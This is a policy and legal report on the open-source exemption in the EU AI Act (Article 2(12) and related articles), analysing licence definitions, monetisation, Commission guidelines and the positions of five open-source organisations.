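# How open-source foundations responded to the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

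## The exemption and the five organisations

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its duties increase with the risk an AI system poses, and most of them fall on whoever brings the system to the EU market. Much of the software in these systems is open source, meaning its authors publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The EU's legislators did not want to apply the whole law to those authors, so Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems, with exceptions.

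Suppose volunteers write a program that scores how well one text matches another, and publish it in an open repository. A company downloads it, trains it on past job applications and sells it to employers as a tool for deciding whom to interview. If the tool rejects good candidates because of their age, responsibility must fall on the volunteers, who have never heard of the company, on the company, which may not fully understand the code it sells, or on the employer. Five organisations with a stake in who is responsible have commented on the Act or on what open source means for AI: the Open Source Initiative, Linux Foundation Europe, the Eclipse Foundation, OpenForum Europe and the Free Software Foundation Europe.

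### What Article 2(12) exempts

The exemption is one sentence long. Under the current text, an AI system with a free and open-source licence is outside the Act unless someone places it on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or it falls under Article 5 or Article 50. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this text with all changes marked. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring. Article 50 requires transparency. The maker of a chatbot must let people know that they are talking to a machine, and the maker of an image generator must mark its output as artificial.

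The exemption covers AI systems, and a model becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to recital 97 of the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles, and they guide interpretation but create no duties. Someone who publishes only the weights of a large language model, the numbers that training produces, therefore has to look for relief in other articles.

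The other condition is the licence, and people disagree about which AI releases should be called "open source". The exemption matters only from release onward, because Article 2(8) already excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### Who is who in the Act

A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the company is the provider of the hiring tool and the employer is the deployer.

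Whether the volunteers are also providers depends on two more terms. *Placing on the market* means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A free release can therefore meet the definition, but only if it is part of a commercial activity. *Putting into service* means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or putting it to one's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. This definition doesn't require a commercial activity, so a university that assembles an exam-marking system from open code and uses it on its own students puts it into service even though it sells nothing.

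An AI system can be *high-risk* under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check the product. Medical devices are a typical example. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and hiring. The company's tool falls under Article 6(2).

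The volunteers' program is a *component* of that tool. Under recital 103, the components of an AI system can include software, data, models, tools, services and processes. The open-source exceptions do not cover components that someone sells or otherwise monetises. A *general-purpose AI model* is also a component, but it has its own chapter in the Act. It can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many different systems. Large language models are the usual example.

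### What a high-risk provider must do

The exemption's stakes are clearest in the duties of a high-risk provider. Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the system against metrics fixed in advance. Article 10 covers data governance. The provider must know where its training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it, examine it for bias, and make sure it is sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider must prepare before the system reaches the market and keep up to date afterwards. The Act also requires automatic logs, instructions for use and human oversight.

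The provider then has to show that the system meets these requirements, in a procedure called conformity assessment, and affix the CE marking, by which a maker declares that a product conforms to EU law. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide on the Linux Foundation Europe website, describes these processes as "significantly beyond typical practices of open source developers". He is right about the gap, but he overstates the need for third-party assessment, which he lists as a duty of high-risk providers in general. Under recital 125, providers assess most high-risk systems outside product law themselves, except biometric ones, so the company with the hiring tool would normally do its own assessment.

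Even self-assessment is a poor fit for a volunteer project. Most of the duties depend on an intended purpose, and a text-matching program in a public repository may have hundreds of uses that its developers never thought of. They have not seen the job applications on which the company trained it, so they cannot check them for bias. They usually do not know who is running the program, so they can hardly monitor the results. Contributors also come and go, while the duties last as long as the product does. The Act eases some requirements for small companies, for instance with a simplified form for technical documentation, but this changes only the paperwork, not the underlying requirements.

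### The other open-source provisions

Three more articles contain open-source provisions. Each lifts a particular duty and leaves the rest of the Act as it is.

| Provision | Duty it lifts | Who benefits | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25(4) | A written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system, specifying the information, technical access and help that the maker needs in order to comply | Third parties who offer the public tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence | No relief for general-purpose AI models |
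| Article 53(2) | Technical documentation of a model, and information for companies that build the model into their own systems | Providers of general-purpose AI models under such a licence who also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage | The copyright policy and the public summary of training content remain; no relief for models with systemic risk |
| Article 54(6) | Appointment of an authorised representative in the EU | Providers outside the EU who release general-purpose AI models on the same open terms | No relief for models with systemic risk |

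The Act classes the most capable or most widely used models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These models stay under the full rules even when they are open because, according to Recital 104, legislators did not consider an open licence and a transparent model sufficient grounds for exempting the provider. The recital also explains that every open model still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data because publishing the weights reveals little about that data.

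The volunteers in the example would rely on Article 25(4), because their program is a component, not a general-purpose model. If the company had built its tool on an open language model instead, the model's provider could not use that waiver and would have to rely on Article 53(2). The two articles also set different conditions. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal, notes that Article 25(4) uses the phrase "free and open-source licence" without further explanation, while the provisions on models add some description.

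### The 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but left the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. Within Article 2, it replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 and added paragraph 13, on overlaps with product law. It also replaced the main paragraph of Article 25(4) but kept the open-source waiver. That waiver now matters more because the amendment added Article 25(4) to the provisions whose breach can bring a fine.

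The largest change is a delay to the high-risk duties. They were to start on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A tool already on the market before the duties start stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 25 belongs to the same part of the Act as the other high-risk duties, so its waiver has no effect until they start. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

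The amendment left the exemption's wording unchanged but altered its scope by expanding one exception and narrowing another. It added to Article 5 a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also narrowed Article 6 somewhat, so that AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

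### The five organisations

The five organisations are different kinds of body, and their publications carry different weight. Some are guidance, in which a writer explains the law to developers. Others are joint letters and agreements, which show what the signatories could accept together but may reveal little about what any of them would have written alone. Neither the guidance nor the joint texts are the same as a formal position on Article 2(12).

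The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, which much of the software world uses to judge whether a licence is open source. It speaks for that standard and the community around it. Its main contribution is the Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, which sets out when an AI system can be called open source. This definition is much more relevant to the first half of Article 2(12) than to the exceptions.

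The Eclipse Foundation, an international association based in Brussels, has over 385 members and hosts more than 420 open-source projects, including software for cars and industrial devices. *The Open Source Initiative and the Eclipse Foundation to Collaborate* (Harris, 2024) announced an agreement of 14 November 2024 under which the two organisations share information on AI regulation and cooperate in presenting open-source principles to policymakers. Mike Milinkovich, the foundation's executive director, said at the time that no issue was more pressing for the community than regulatory recognition of open-source AI systems. The announcement states a common purpose and does not mention Article 2(12).

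Linux Foundation Europe is the European arm of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that uses money from corporate members to support the Linux operating system and many other projects. Osborne's guide of 3 April 2025 is the organisation's most detailed text on the exemption, which he calls narrow. The guide has a disclaimer that it is not legal advice, and it gives the pre-amendment dates for the high-risk duties.

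OpenForum Europe is a think tank that works on policy for open technologies. It does not run software projects, so it can explain and argue but has no developer community of its own to commit. Its post *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (1 April 2025) quotes Article 2(12) alongside the warning about monetised components. Much of the post concerns the standards and codes that companies will use to show compliance. Early drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models contained two requirements that open-source projects could not have met, because they would have had to restrict how people use their software. The third draft removed both problems.

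The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) campaigns for users' freedom to run, study, share and improve software. It prefers the term "free software" to "open source". Its *List of pages tagged "AI"* includes an appeal on the AI Act from March 2022 and two news items from May and June 2023 on the European Parliament's plans to protect free software. All three were published before negotiators agreed on the final text in December 2023, so they are evidence of what FSFE wanted from the exemption, not of its view of the result. In April 2024 the foundation published *Free Software and AI openness*, a paper on licences that are presented as free and open source but limit what users may do. The list also includes a July 2025 podcast episode about a call for the Commission to implement the Act.

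## Which releases count as open source

The exemption in Article 2(12) depends on the term "free and open-source licences", but the Act's articles neither define it nor refer to the Open Source Initiative's list of approved licences. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) argues that the missing definition encourages companies to build "openish" systems. Recital 102 partly fills the gap by describing the rights a licence must grant, and recital 103 does so by addressing monetisation.

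### What the recitals require

Under recital 102, a free and open-source licence lets people share software, data and models openly, and lets users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute them or modified versions thereof". The licence may require users to credit the original provider and to keep identical or comparable terms when they pass the work on, so copyleft licences, which keep modified versions open, qualify. The recital leaves it unclear whether users can still "freely" use a model if its licence forbids a few harmful uses.

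Recital 103 excludes monetised components from the exemption, and monetisation covers not only sales but also paid technical support and other services related to the component. It also covers using personal data for anything except improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises do not count, and neither does merely publishing in an open repository. Read literally, the recital would exclude components from companies that give their software away and charge for help with it, which is a very common business model in open source.

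In his guide for Linux Foundation Europe, Osborne takes the test at face value and says that developers who monetise their components should not expect the exemptions to apply. He quotes the sentence on repositories but does not discuss paid support. OpenForum Europe contrasts the recital with Article 2(12) but does not resolve the tension, and its quotation replaces the words on support with an ellipsis. So neither text helps a company that gives a model away and sells maintenance. Neither Osborne nor OpenForum Europe raises the more basic doubt that the test may not be binding, since Article 2(12) contains no condition about money. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot by itself add a condition to it.

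### The argument about openwashing

The Open Source Initiative has concentrated on restrictive licences and missing information. Its argument begins with how the exemption was drafted. Jordan Maris, the Initiative's EU policy analyst, who used to work for the EU, calls Article 2(12) "an imprecise exemption" in his slides *Why Europe needs the OSAID*. In a forum thread about the Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, he writes that he was responsible for creating the exemption, and that nobody knew at the time what open source AI meant. His account is good evidence of how the imprecision arose, although a court would start from the text of the law.

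The next premise is that companies exploit the gap through *openwashing*, which means calling a model open source although its licence or missing parts deny users the usual freedoms. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, told Euronews (2024) that Microsoft and Google had stopped using the term for models that were not fully open, but that talks with Meta had produced no result. His account is evidence of loose labelling, but it doesn't show that any company had relied on the label to avoid a duty, and the duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025.

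According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), people who build on these models need enough information to check data quality, bias, copyright and data protection, and to rule out poisoned training data. A company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model can test the tool's output, but it will struggle to explain or remove a bias if it knows nothing about the training data. The Initiative concludes that models with restricted licences or undisclosed training methods should not count as open source.

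Thirty-one Members of the European Parliament, 18 of them Social Democrats, signed a letter making much the same case to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, on 10 April 2025. The Initiative hosts the letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), on its website. The members write that the Parliament meant to exempt systems whose licence restricts neither the user nor the use. They cite Meta, which they say "prohibits the use of its Llama models" for training other AI systems and requires anyone with a highly successful Llama-based system to negotiate a special licence. They do not name a Llama version, but according to *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's law blog, the Llama 2 licence of July 2023 contains both restrictions, with the special terms beginning at 700 million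 monthly active users.

The members also object that large companies withhold code and information about training data. They ask the Commission to clarify that systems with these omissions are not open source under the Act, and to consider issuing guidance.

The Act firmly supports the complaint about licences, because a user who needs Meta's permission above a certain size cannot "freely" use the model. It gives much less support to the complaint about training data. Providers of open models must still publish a summary of their training content, which would hardly be necessary if an open-source release already had to disclose the data. Because Llama is a model, the dispute first concerns Article 53(2), and it concerns Article 2(12) only when someone releases a complete system.

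### The Definition and the Framework

The Open Source Initiative wrote its own test, the Open Source AI Definition, after consulting more than 100 participants from 27 countries. A system passes if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and if the developer releases what a skilled person needs to modify it. That includes the weights, the training code and the code used to create the dataset.

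Training data was the hardest part of deciding which releases count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, divides it into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally redistribute. For the second class, publicly viewable data, and the third, data obtainable from others, even for a fee, they must explain where to get it. The fourth class is data they cannot share at all, such as medical records, which they must describe in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative chose this compromise because the law often permits training on data that nobody may republish, and a stricter rule would confine open source AI to the few fields with fully open data.

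A critic in the forum thread replied that the last two classes leave "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance". Maris knew of no system that met the Definition while withholding its dataset, though the Definition was still new. Volunteers tested existing models against the Definition, and Pythia and OLMo passed while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative treats these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models.

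OpenForum Europe welcomed the Definition, finding the spirit of the text "clear and sensible" and good enough for the main cases. It expected some aspects to need further work, and expected the idea of sufficient data information to change with the technology. It most valued that the Definition treats a release as either open source or not, and argued that degrees of openness would obscure whether users have the four freedoms.

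The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework ranks models in three classes by *completeness*, meaning how many of 17 components the developer has released. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) treats a licence as either open or not, so the classes don't measure degrees of openness in licensing. A component under a restrictive licence doesn't count. The paper therefore classifies BLOOM, a research model with use restrictions, as only "source-available".

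| What the developer must release | Article 53(2) of the Act | Class III, Open Model | Class II, Open Tooling | Class I, Open Science | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code that prepares the dataset | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No, but a separate duty requires a public summary | A short description, called a data card | A data card | The datasets | All data that is legally shareable, and details of the rest |

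The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition has stricter requirements for dataset code than Class II of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, but looser requirements for data than Class I. In practice, the two organisations disagree about Class III, which the Linux Foundation calls an "Open Model" and the Initiative would not call open source.

The Framework also exposed a licensing problem. Many developers release weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which were written for software. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, and that their status under such licences is untested and legally unclear. According to the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, the effort to put the Framework into practice led to OpenMDW, a permissive licence that covers a model's code, weights, data and documentation together. The Linux Foundation's *Why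 We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) says that Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Meta collaborated on it. Meta, which the Initiative accuses of openwashing, therefore helped to write an unrestricted licence.

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 of the licence to the Initiative for approval, in Dolan's message *For Approval*. The licence applies to whatever materials a developer provides, so a model can be released under it and still fail the Definition if the developer keeps the training code private.

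### Licences that restrict behaviour

FSFE's April 2024 paper, *Free Software and AI openness*, opposes using licences to control how people use AI, because such terms affect who controls the technology and make it harder to combine software from several sources. If a developer joins three components and each licence has its own list of forbidden uses, the product has to respect all three lists, and some licences do not allow added restrictions at all. The foundation recommends preserving the four software freedoms and keeping AI licences compatible with existing free software licences. The paper supports the Open Source AI Definition's rule on use, but it appeared six months before the Definition and does not endorse its rule on data.

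The Eclipse Foundation has said less about its own view. Its agreement with the Initiative, as Harris announced it, aims to align new AI rules with "widely recognised OSI open source definitions" and to give policymakers clear terms. This shows that Eclipse supports the Initiative's role in maintaining the standard, but not what Eclipse thinks about any particular licence or about training data.

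### The Code of Practice

Restrictions on use became a practical problem in the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that providers of general-purpose models can follow to demonstrate compliance. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required providers to have an acceptable use policy that listed forbidden uses, explained how they monitor users, and set criteria for closing accounts. The draft also encouraged them to supply a model only to customers who promised to prevent output that repeatedly copies protected works. These terms are hard to apply to someone who downloads weights and runs them at home, because that person has no account to close and may never have contacted the provider.

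The Open Source Initiative objected in the first round of feedback that developers would have to choose between following the Code and being open source, because the sixth rule of its Open Source Definition for software forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. It added that nobody could enforce restrictions on use for a model that users run themselves. The second draft was no better, and the Initiative and like-minded organisations wrote to the chairs.

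The third draft, of 11 March 2025, changed both points. Providers could now answer "none exists" to the documentation form's question about a use policy. Maris notes that this helped every provider, including those with closed models. On copyright, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) told providers to prohibit infringing uses in their terms but exempted models under a free and open-source licence.

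The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), published in July 2025, keeps the exemption but adds a small duty for open-source providers who sign it. They must alert users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, "without prejudice to the free and open source nature of the license". Communia (2025), an association that defends the public domain, pointed out that a free licence could not have contained the contractual ban. All signatories, open or closed, must still build technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright in the training material.

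The copyright clause was the more serious threat because Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from the documentation duties, including the use policy, but not from the copyright policy. The Initiative's statement that these developers could not have implemented the early drafts is therefore too broad, since they would not have needed to implement the use policy.

### The Commission's guidelines

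The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, partly met the members' request for guidance. The guidelines interpret the exemptions for models in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). They do not directly cover Article 2(12), the exemption for systems, but they rely on recitals 102 and 103, which the Commission would probably read the same way for systems.

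A licence does not qualify as open source if it denies any of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute the model. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include research-only clauses, bans on redistribution and a requirement for extra licensing above a certain number of monthly users. The last example describes the Llama clause without naming it, and the Commission agrees with the Initiative and the members of Parliament that such a clause disqualifies a licence. It disagrees with them on training data, because it accepts that an open release may reveal little about the data.

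The guidelines also depart from the Initiative and FSFE on restrictions. They allow licensors to include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph, under which a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and comparable terms of distribution. A model with a short list of forbidden uses might therefore still qualify, although the Initiative would reject it outright.

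The Commission allows providers to charge for more than a literal reading of recital 103 would. They may sell optional support and premium versions, as long as the model itself remains free and usable. A provider loses the exemption if it charges commercial users, requires people to buy support to get access, or offers the model only on its own platform behind a fee or advertisements. Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the data is used only for the model's security. These rules leave supporters of paid open source with far more options than Osborne's warning suggested.

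Two months after the guidelines, *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) still listed which licences comply as an open problem. *Europe and Open Source AI*, a report of August 2026, calls the definition unsettled and urges the EU to adopt the Initiative's Definition as a minimum for funding. This would give the Initiative's Definition practical force without changing the Act.

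### Three releases

A developer might publish a language model's weights under Apache 2.0, with a description of the architecture and instructions for use, but no training data or training code. The licence grants all the rights in recital 102, so the developer qualifies for the exemption in Article 53(2) unless the model poses systemic risk. The same release fails the Open Source AI Definition. It can reach Class III of the Framework if the developer adds a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. The Act is more permissive than the Initiative in this case, and someone who builds on the model may lack information that the Initiative considers essential.

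A model under a Llama-type licence fails all of these tests because of the user threshold, so its provider must supply the full documentation. A downstream developer cannot fix this by fine-tuning the model and releasing the result under Apache 2.0. White and colleagues observe that people do this although the original licence does not allow it. Losing the Article 2(12) exemption would make little difference for a spam filter built on such a model, since Osborne notes that minimal-risk systems have no duties under the Act to be exempted from.

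The last case is a company that gives its model away under an open licence and sells support. The Open Source AI Definition has no test of how a developer earns money. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company keeps its exemption if the support is optional and loses it if the model does not work without a contract. Security updates are harder to classify because the Commission lists paid "update systems" among the acceptable extras, but treats paid services as monetisation when they are inseparable from the model's security and the model would not work without them. A company that reserves urgent security fixes for paying customers, while the old version keeps running for everyone else, could arguably keep or lose the exemption.

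## When an open-source system falls back under the law

A system with a suitable licence still loses the exemption if what it does makes it high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules. OpenForum Europe had broadly accepted these exceptions more than a year before the Act became law.

### The letter of April 2023

On 14 April 2023, OpenForum Europe and seven other organisations wrote to the members of the European Parliament leading its work on the Act. The others were GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. Open Future, a think tank, posted the letter as *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023).

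The full text, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, sets out three exceptions to the draft exemption of the time. One covered all commercially deployed open-source systems. Another covered systems that were high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties, if they were put into service. The last covered every general-purpose system, whatever its use. The signatories called much of this scope "well-reasoned" and asked Parliament to strike only the exception for general-purpose AI.

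Their main worry was the burden on research groups. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models, had released 154 models for each of 16 architectures in a single project. The draft would have required it to register nearly 2,500 models in an EU database, although it released them for scientists to study and did not deploy them.

Muller and Rebrean's *AIA Trilogue Topics* reports that Parliament's June 2023 position kept the exception, so the exemption still did not apply to foundation models, Parliament's term for general-purpose models. The final Article 2(12) omits the exception, as the signatories wanted. But the separate chapter on general-purpose models exempts open models from only some of its requirements, so a group like EleutherAI does not need conformity assessment for its models but still has some duties.

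One signatory soon complained that the law had become too lenient. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller wanted to limit the exemption to systems and opposed the extra relief for open models. He argued that the documentation duties were light and that any well-run open-source project would meet them anyway. Waiving them, he said, would let open models be less transparent than closed ones and reward companies that adopt an open licence just to avoid paperwork. OpenForum Europe, which had signed the April letter, did not sign this analysis.

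The final exemption, in Article 2(12), is also broader than the letter on commercial use. The signatories had accepted that the Act should cover every commercially deployed system, but the article has no such exception. A company that uses an open-source spam filter in its business can rely on the exemption, but a company that sells one has to consider the monetisation test in recital 103.

### Publishing in a repository

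The letter's annex contains a draft recital, dated 23 March 2023, that would have given developers much more certainty. Under that draft, neither developing open-source components in public nor putting them in an open repository "should constitute a placing on the market or putting into service". The signatories thought this clarity essential for open collaboration in the EU. Recital 103 of the final Act is weaker, providing that publication in an open repository "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation".

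Monetising a component affects whether the exemption is available, while placing a system on the market affects whether the exceptions to it apply and whether the developer is a provider at all. The draft recital treated prices, paid support, platforms for other services and the use of personal data as signs of commercial activity, and so of being on the market. The final recital uses much the same list to define monetisation. Developers therefore lost a list that would have helped them judge whether a release was commercial, in addition to the sentence that protected repositories.

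That leaves the definition of making available on the market, which depends on whether the supply is part of a commercial activity. Suppose a student uploads a finished program for ranking job applicants and recommends it to employers. She earns nothing from it and runs no business, so she has a good argument that she never placed it on the market. If a company uploads the same program to attract customers for its paid personnel software, the argument is much weaker, because a free supply can be part of a commercial activity. Even the draft recital might not have protected the company, since the recital treated providing a platform for selling other services as a sign of commercial activity.

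Many foundation projects are somewhere between commercial and non-commercial. A non-profit hosts the code, companies pay some of the people who write it, and those companies may sell products that depend on it. The definition doesn't explain whose commercial activity counts.

The exceptions also apply to systems that someone puts into service, which includes supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, even outside any commercial activity. If an employer downloads the student's program and starts ranking applicants with it, he might argue that she supplied it to him. The word "directly" suggests more contact than an anonymous download, but recital 103 no longer settles the question as the draft version would have.

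### How much the exemption changes

In Linux Foundation Europe's guide to the Act, Osborne argues that the exemption has almost no effect. On this reading, the three exceptions leave only systems with minimal or no risk, such as video games and recommender systems. These have no obligations anyway, "and therefore the exemption is not relevant", Osborne writes. Developers can still follow voluntary codes of conduct.

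The exemption is narrow, but it has some effect, because a few of the Act's duties would otherwise apply to open-source systems outside the three classes excluded from it. Courts are also reluctant to read a provision as doing nothing.

The clearest example is Article 4, on AI literacy, which concerns whether the people who operate an AI system for a provider or deployer understand it well enough. It applies regardless of the system's risk class. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), literacy requirements apply to both providers and deployers of systems under Article 50, including those that are not high-risk. A company that sells a closed spam filter therefore has an obligation under the Act, while the maker of an open-source filter does not. Businesses that use the open-source filter may also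 be exempt, because Article 2(12) exempts the system and not just its provider.

Some systems for uses listed in Annex III are not high-risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts job applications into folders by vacancy might qualify. Article 6(4) requires a provider who concludes that such a system is not high-risk to document the assessment before the system goes on the market. If the program is open source and the conclusion is correct, Article 2(12) removes this duty along with the rest of the Act. If the conclusion is wrong, the program was high-risk all along and the exemption never applied. The developer has to do the assessment to find out which is true, so it would be wise to document it anyway.

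The exemption may also release the first provider from the duty in Article 25(2) to cooperate with a company that turns its system into a high-risk one. Osborne's reading is therefore good practical advice but slightly overstates the law. Article 2(12) spares the makers of low-risk open-source systems some minor duties but none of the expensive ones.

### The argument that the exemption was too broad

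Muller and Rebrean, writing in 2023 for ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, had the opposite concern. They called Parliament's proposal a "blanket exemption", although they noted that it did not cover components placed on the market as part of a prohibited, high-risk or medium-risk system.

Muller and Rebrean's better argument was that if the publisher of an open dataset has no duty to check it, the data may represent some groups badly, and a well-meaning developer may use it to build a discriminatory product. A dataset used for a hiring tool, for example, might contain too few older applicants. They also doubted the economic case for the exemption. Making an unchecked component comply for use in a high-risk system would take significant, perhaps impossible, effort, so a company might prefer a component whose maker had followed the rules.

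They wanted any exemption to depend on a strict definition of open-source components, a review of which duties open-source developers could meet, and a way to intervene if the risks became too great. They also asked legislators to keep the ban on prohibited practices in force for open-source AI.

Supporters of the exemption could reply that the Act still protects the people whom a hiring tool might harm. The company that sells the tool must examine its data for bias, wherever the data came from, and may not sell the tool unless it can show that the tool complies. The difficulty that Muller and Rebrean describe is thus mainly a burden on the company and a reason to avoid poor components. EleutherAI's joint paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* adds that open software, datasets and models let academics, developers, regulators and the public find shortcomings that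 they could not see in a closed system.

This last point is strongest for an open dataset, which a buyer can inspect before using it, and much weaker for a model whose developer publishes the weights but keeps the data private. Muller and Rebrean had anticipated the argument and cited research by Whittaker and colleagues, who found that openness alone does not solve the problem of oversight.

The final law met some of ALLAI's conditions. Its ban on prohibited practices applies to open-source systems. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III within the areas the annex already lists, which would bring open-source systems for those uses back under the Act. But legislators did not include the strict definition ALLAI had asked for.

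### Chatbots, image generators and Article 50

Article 50 is probably the exception that most open-source developers will encounter first, because it covers ordinary products and has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to meet the rules on marking and detecting AI output, according to *AI Transparency* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

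| Provision | Who has the duty | Systems or content | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text | Add a machine-readable mark and make the output detectable as artificial |
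| Article 50(3) | Deployer | Systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features | Inform the people exposed to the system |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Deep fakes, and some published text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content |

The Act allows exceptions to Article 50, for example where it is obvious that a person is talking to a machine, but an open licence is not one of them. In non-binding guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission confirmed that providers and deployers of open-source systems must comply with the article.

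Under the guidelines, an open-source coding agent that converses with its user falls under Article 50(1), the duty to disclose an interaction with AI, but a tool that only completes lines of code does not. Spam filters and automatic translation tools are also outside this duty. Neither coding tool has to mark the code it writes, because source code is outside the marking duty, as McCann FitzGerald note.

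The Commission added a paragraph on components between the May 2026 draft and the final version. Someone who publishes open-source software, data or models that do not amount to an AI system, even in part, has no duties under Article 50. The developer of an image model can therefore publish the weights without a marking system, but whoever adds an interface and places the finished generator on the market must mark its images. The Commission encourages component developers to build in marking where feasible and proportionate. That would help small companies, which may use marking tools from upstream developers but remain responsible for the result.

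In the draft, the European Commission (2026) made providers responsible for informing people throughout a system's life, including after it reached the market. The final text also narrows this responsibility, limiting it to the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". This helps open-source developers, since anyone can remove an AI notice from a copy of their code. Developers must build the notice into their own release, but they have a good argument that they are not responsible for a version from which someone else has deleted it.

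Open-source organisations could comment on the draft through the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which the Eclipse Foundation hosts. *Eclipse Foundation Establishes New Open Source Compliance Initiative* (Waters, 2024) reported that the group would focus on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and also develop good compliance practice more generally. On 20 May 2026 Ciarán O'Riordan, Eclipse's director of European policy, asked members for comments on the Article 50 draft. His message, *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, warned that too little input or complete disagreement might prevent a joint response. In June, his *Welcome & Kick-off save-the-date* told members that the group had made a submission. The timing alone does not show that the submission led to the paragraph on components.

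Jordan Maris of the Open Source Initiative answered O'Riordan's call on the public mailing list. He had few comments on the draft but questioned whether requiring open-source models to implement marking was feasible (Maris, 2026). He did not say why, but one difficulty is that a user who runs the software on their own computer can delete the step that adds the mark. Maris thought the existing rule should be enough, because the requirement applied only to models "placed on the market".

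The paragraph on components in the final guidelines makes Maris's argument unnecessary for models on their own, but the argument is still needed for a complete open-source image generator. There it depends on whether uploading the generator to a repository is a commercial activity, which recital 103 leaves open. If it is, the developer must mark the output. Otherwise, the developer has probably not placed the generator on the market. Maris's short email is evidence of how the Initiative's policy analyst understands the rule, but it is not a formal position of the Initiative.

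### The draft guidelines on high-risk systems

The more burdensome exception covers high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the Act bases on the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. An open-source project's description of its software can therefore serve as evidence of that purpose. A program presented as a general text-matching tool is less likely to count as high-risk than the same code advertised for ranking job applicants.

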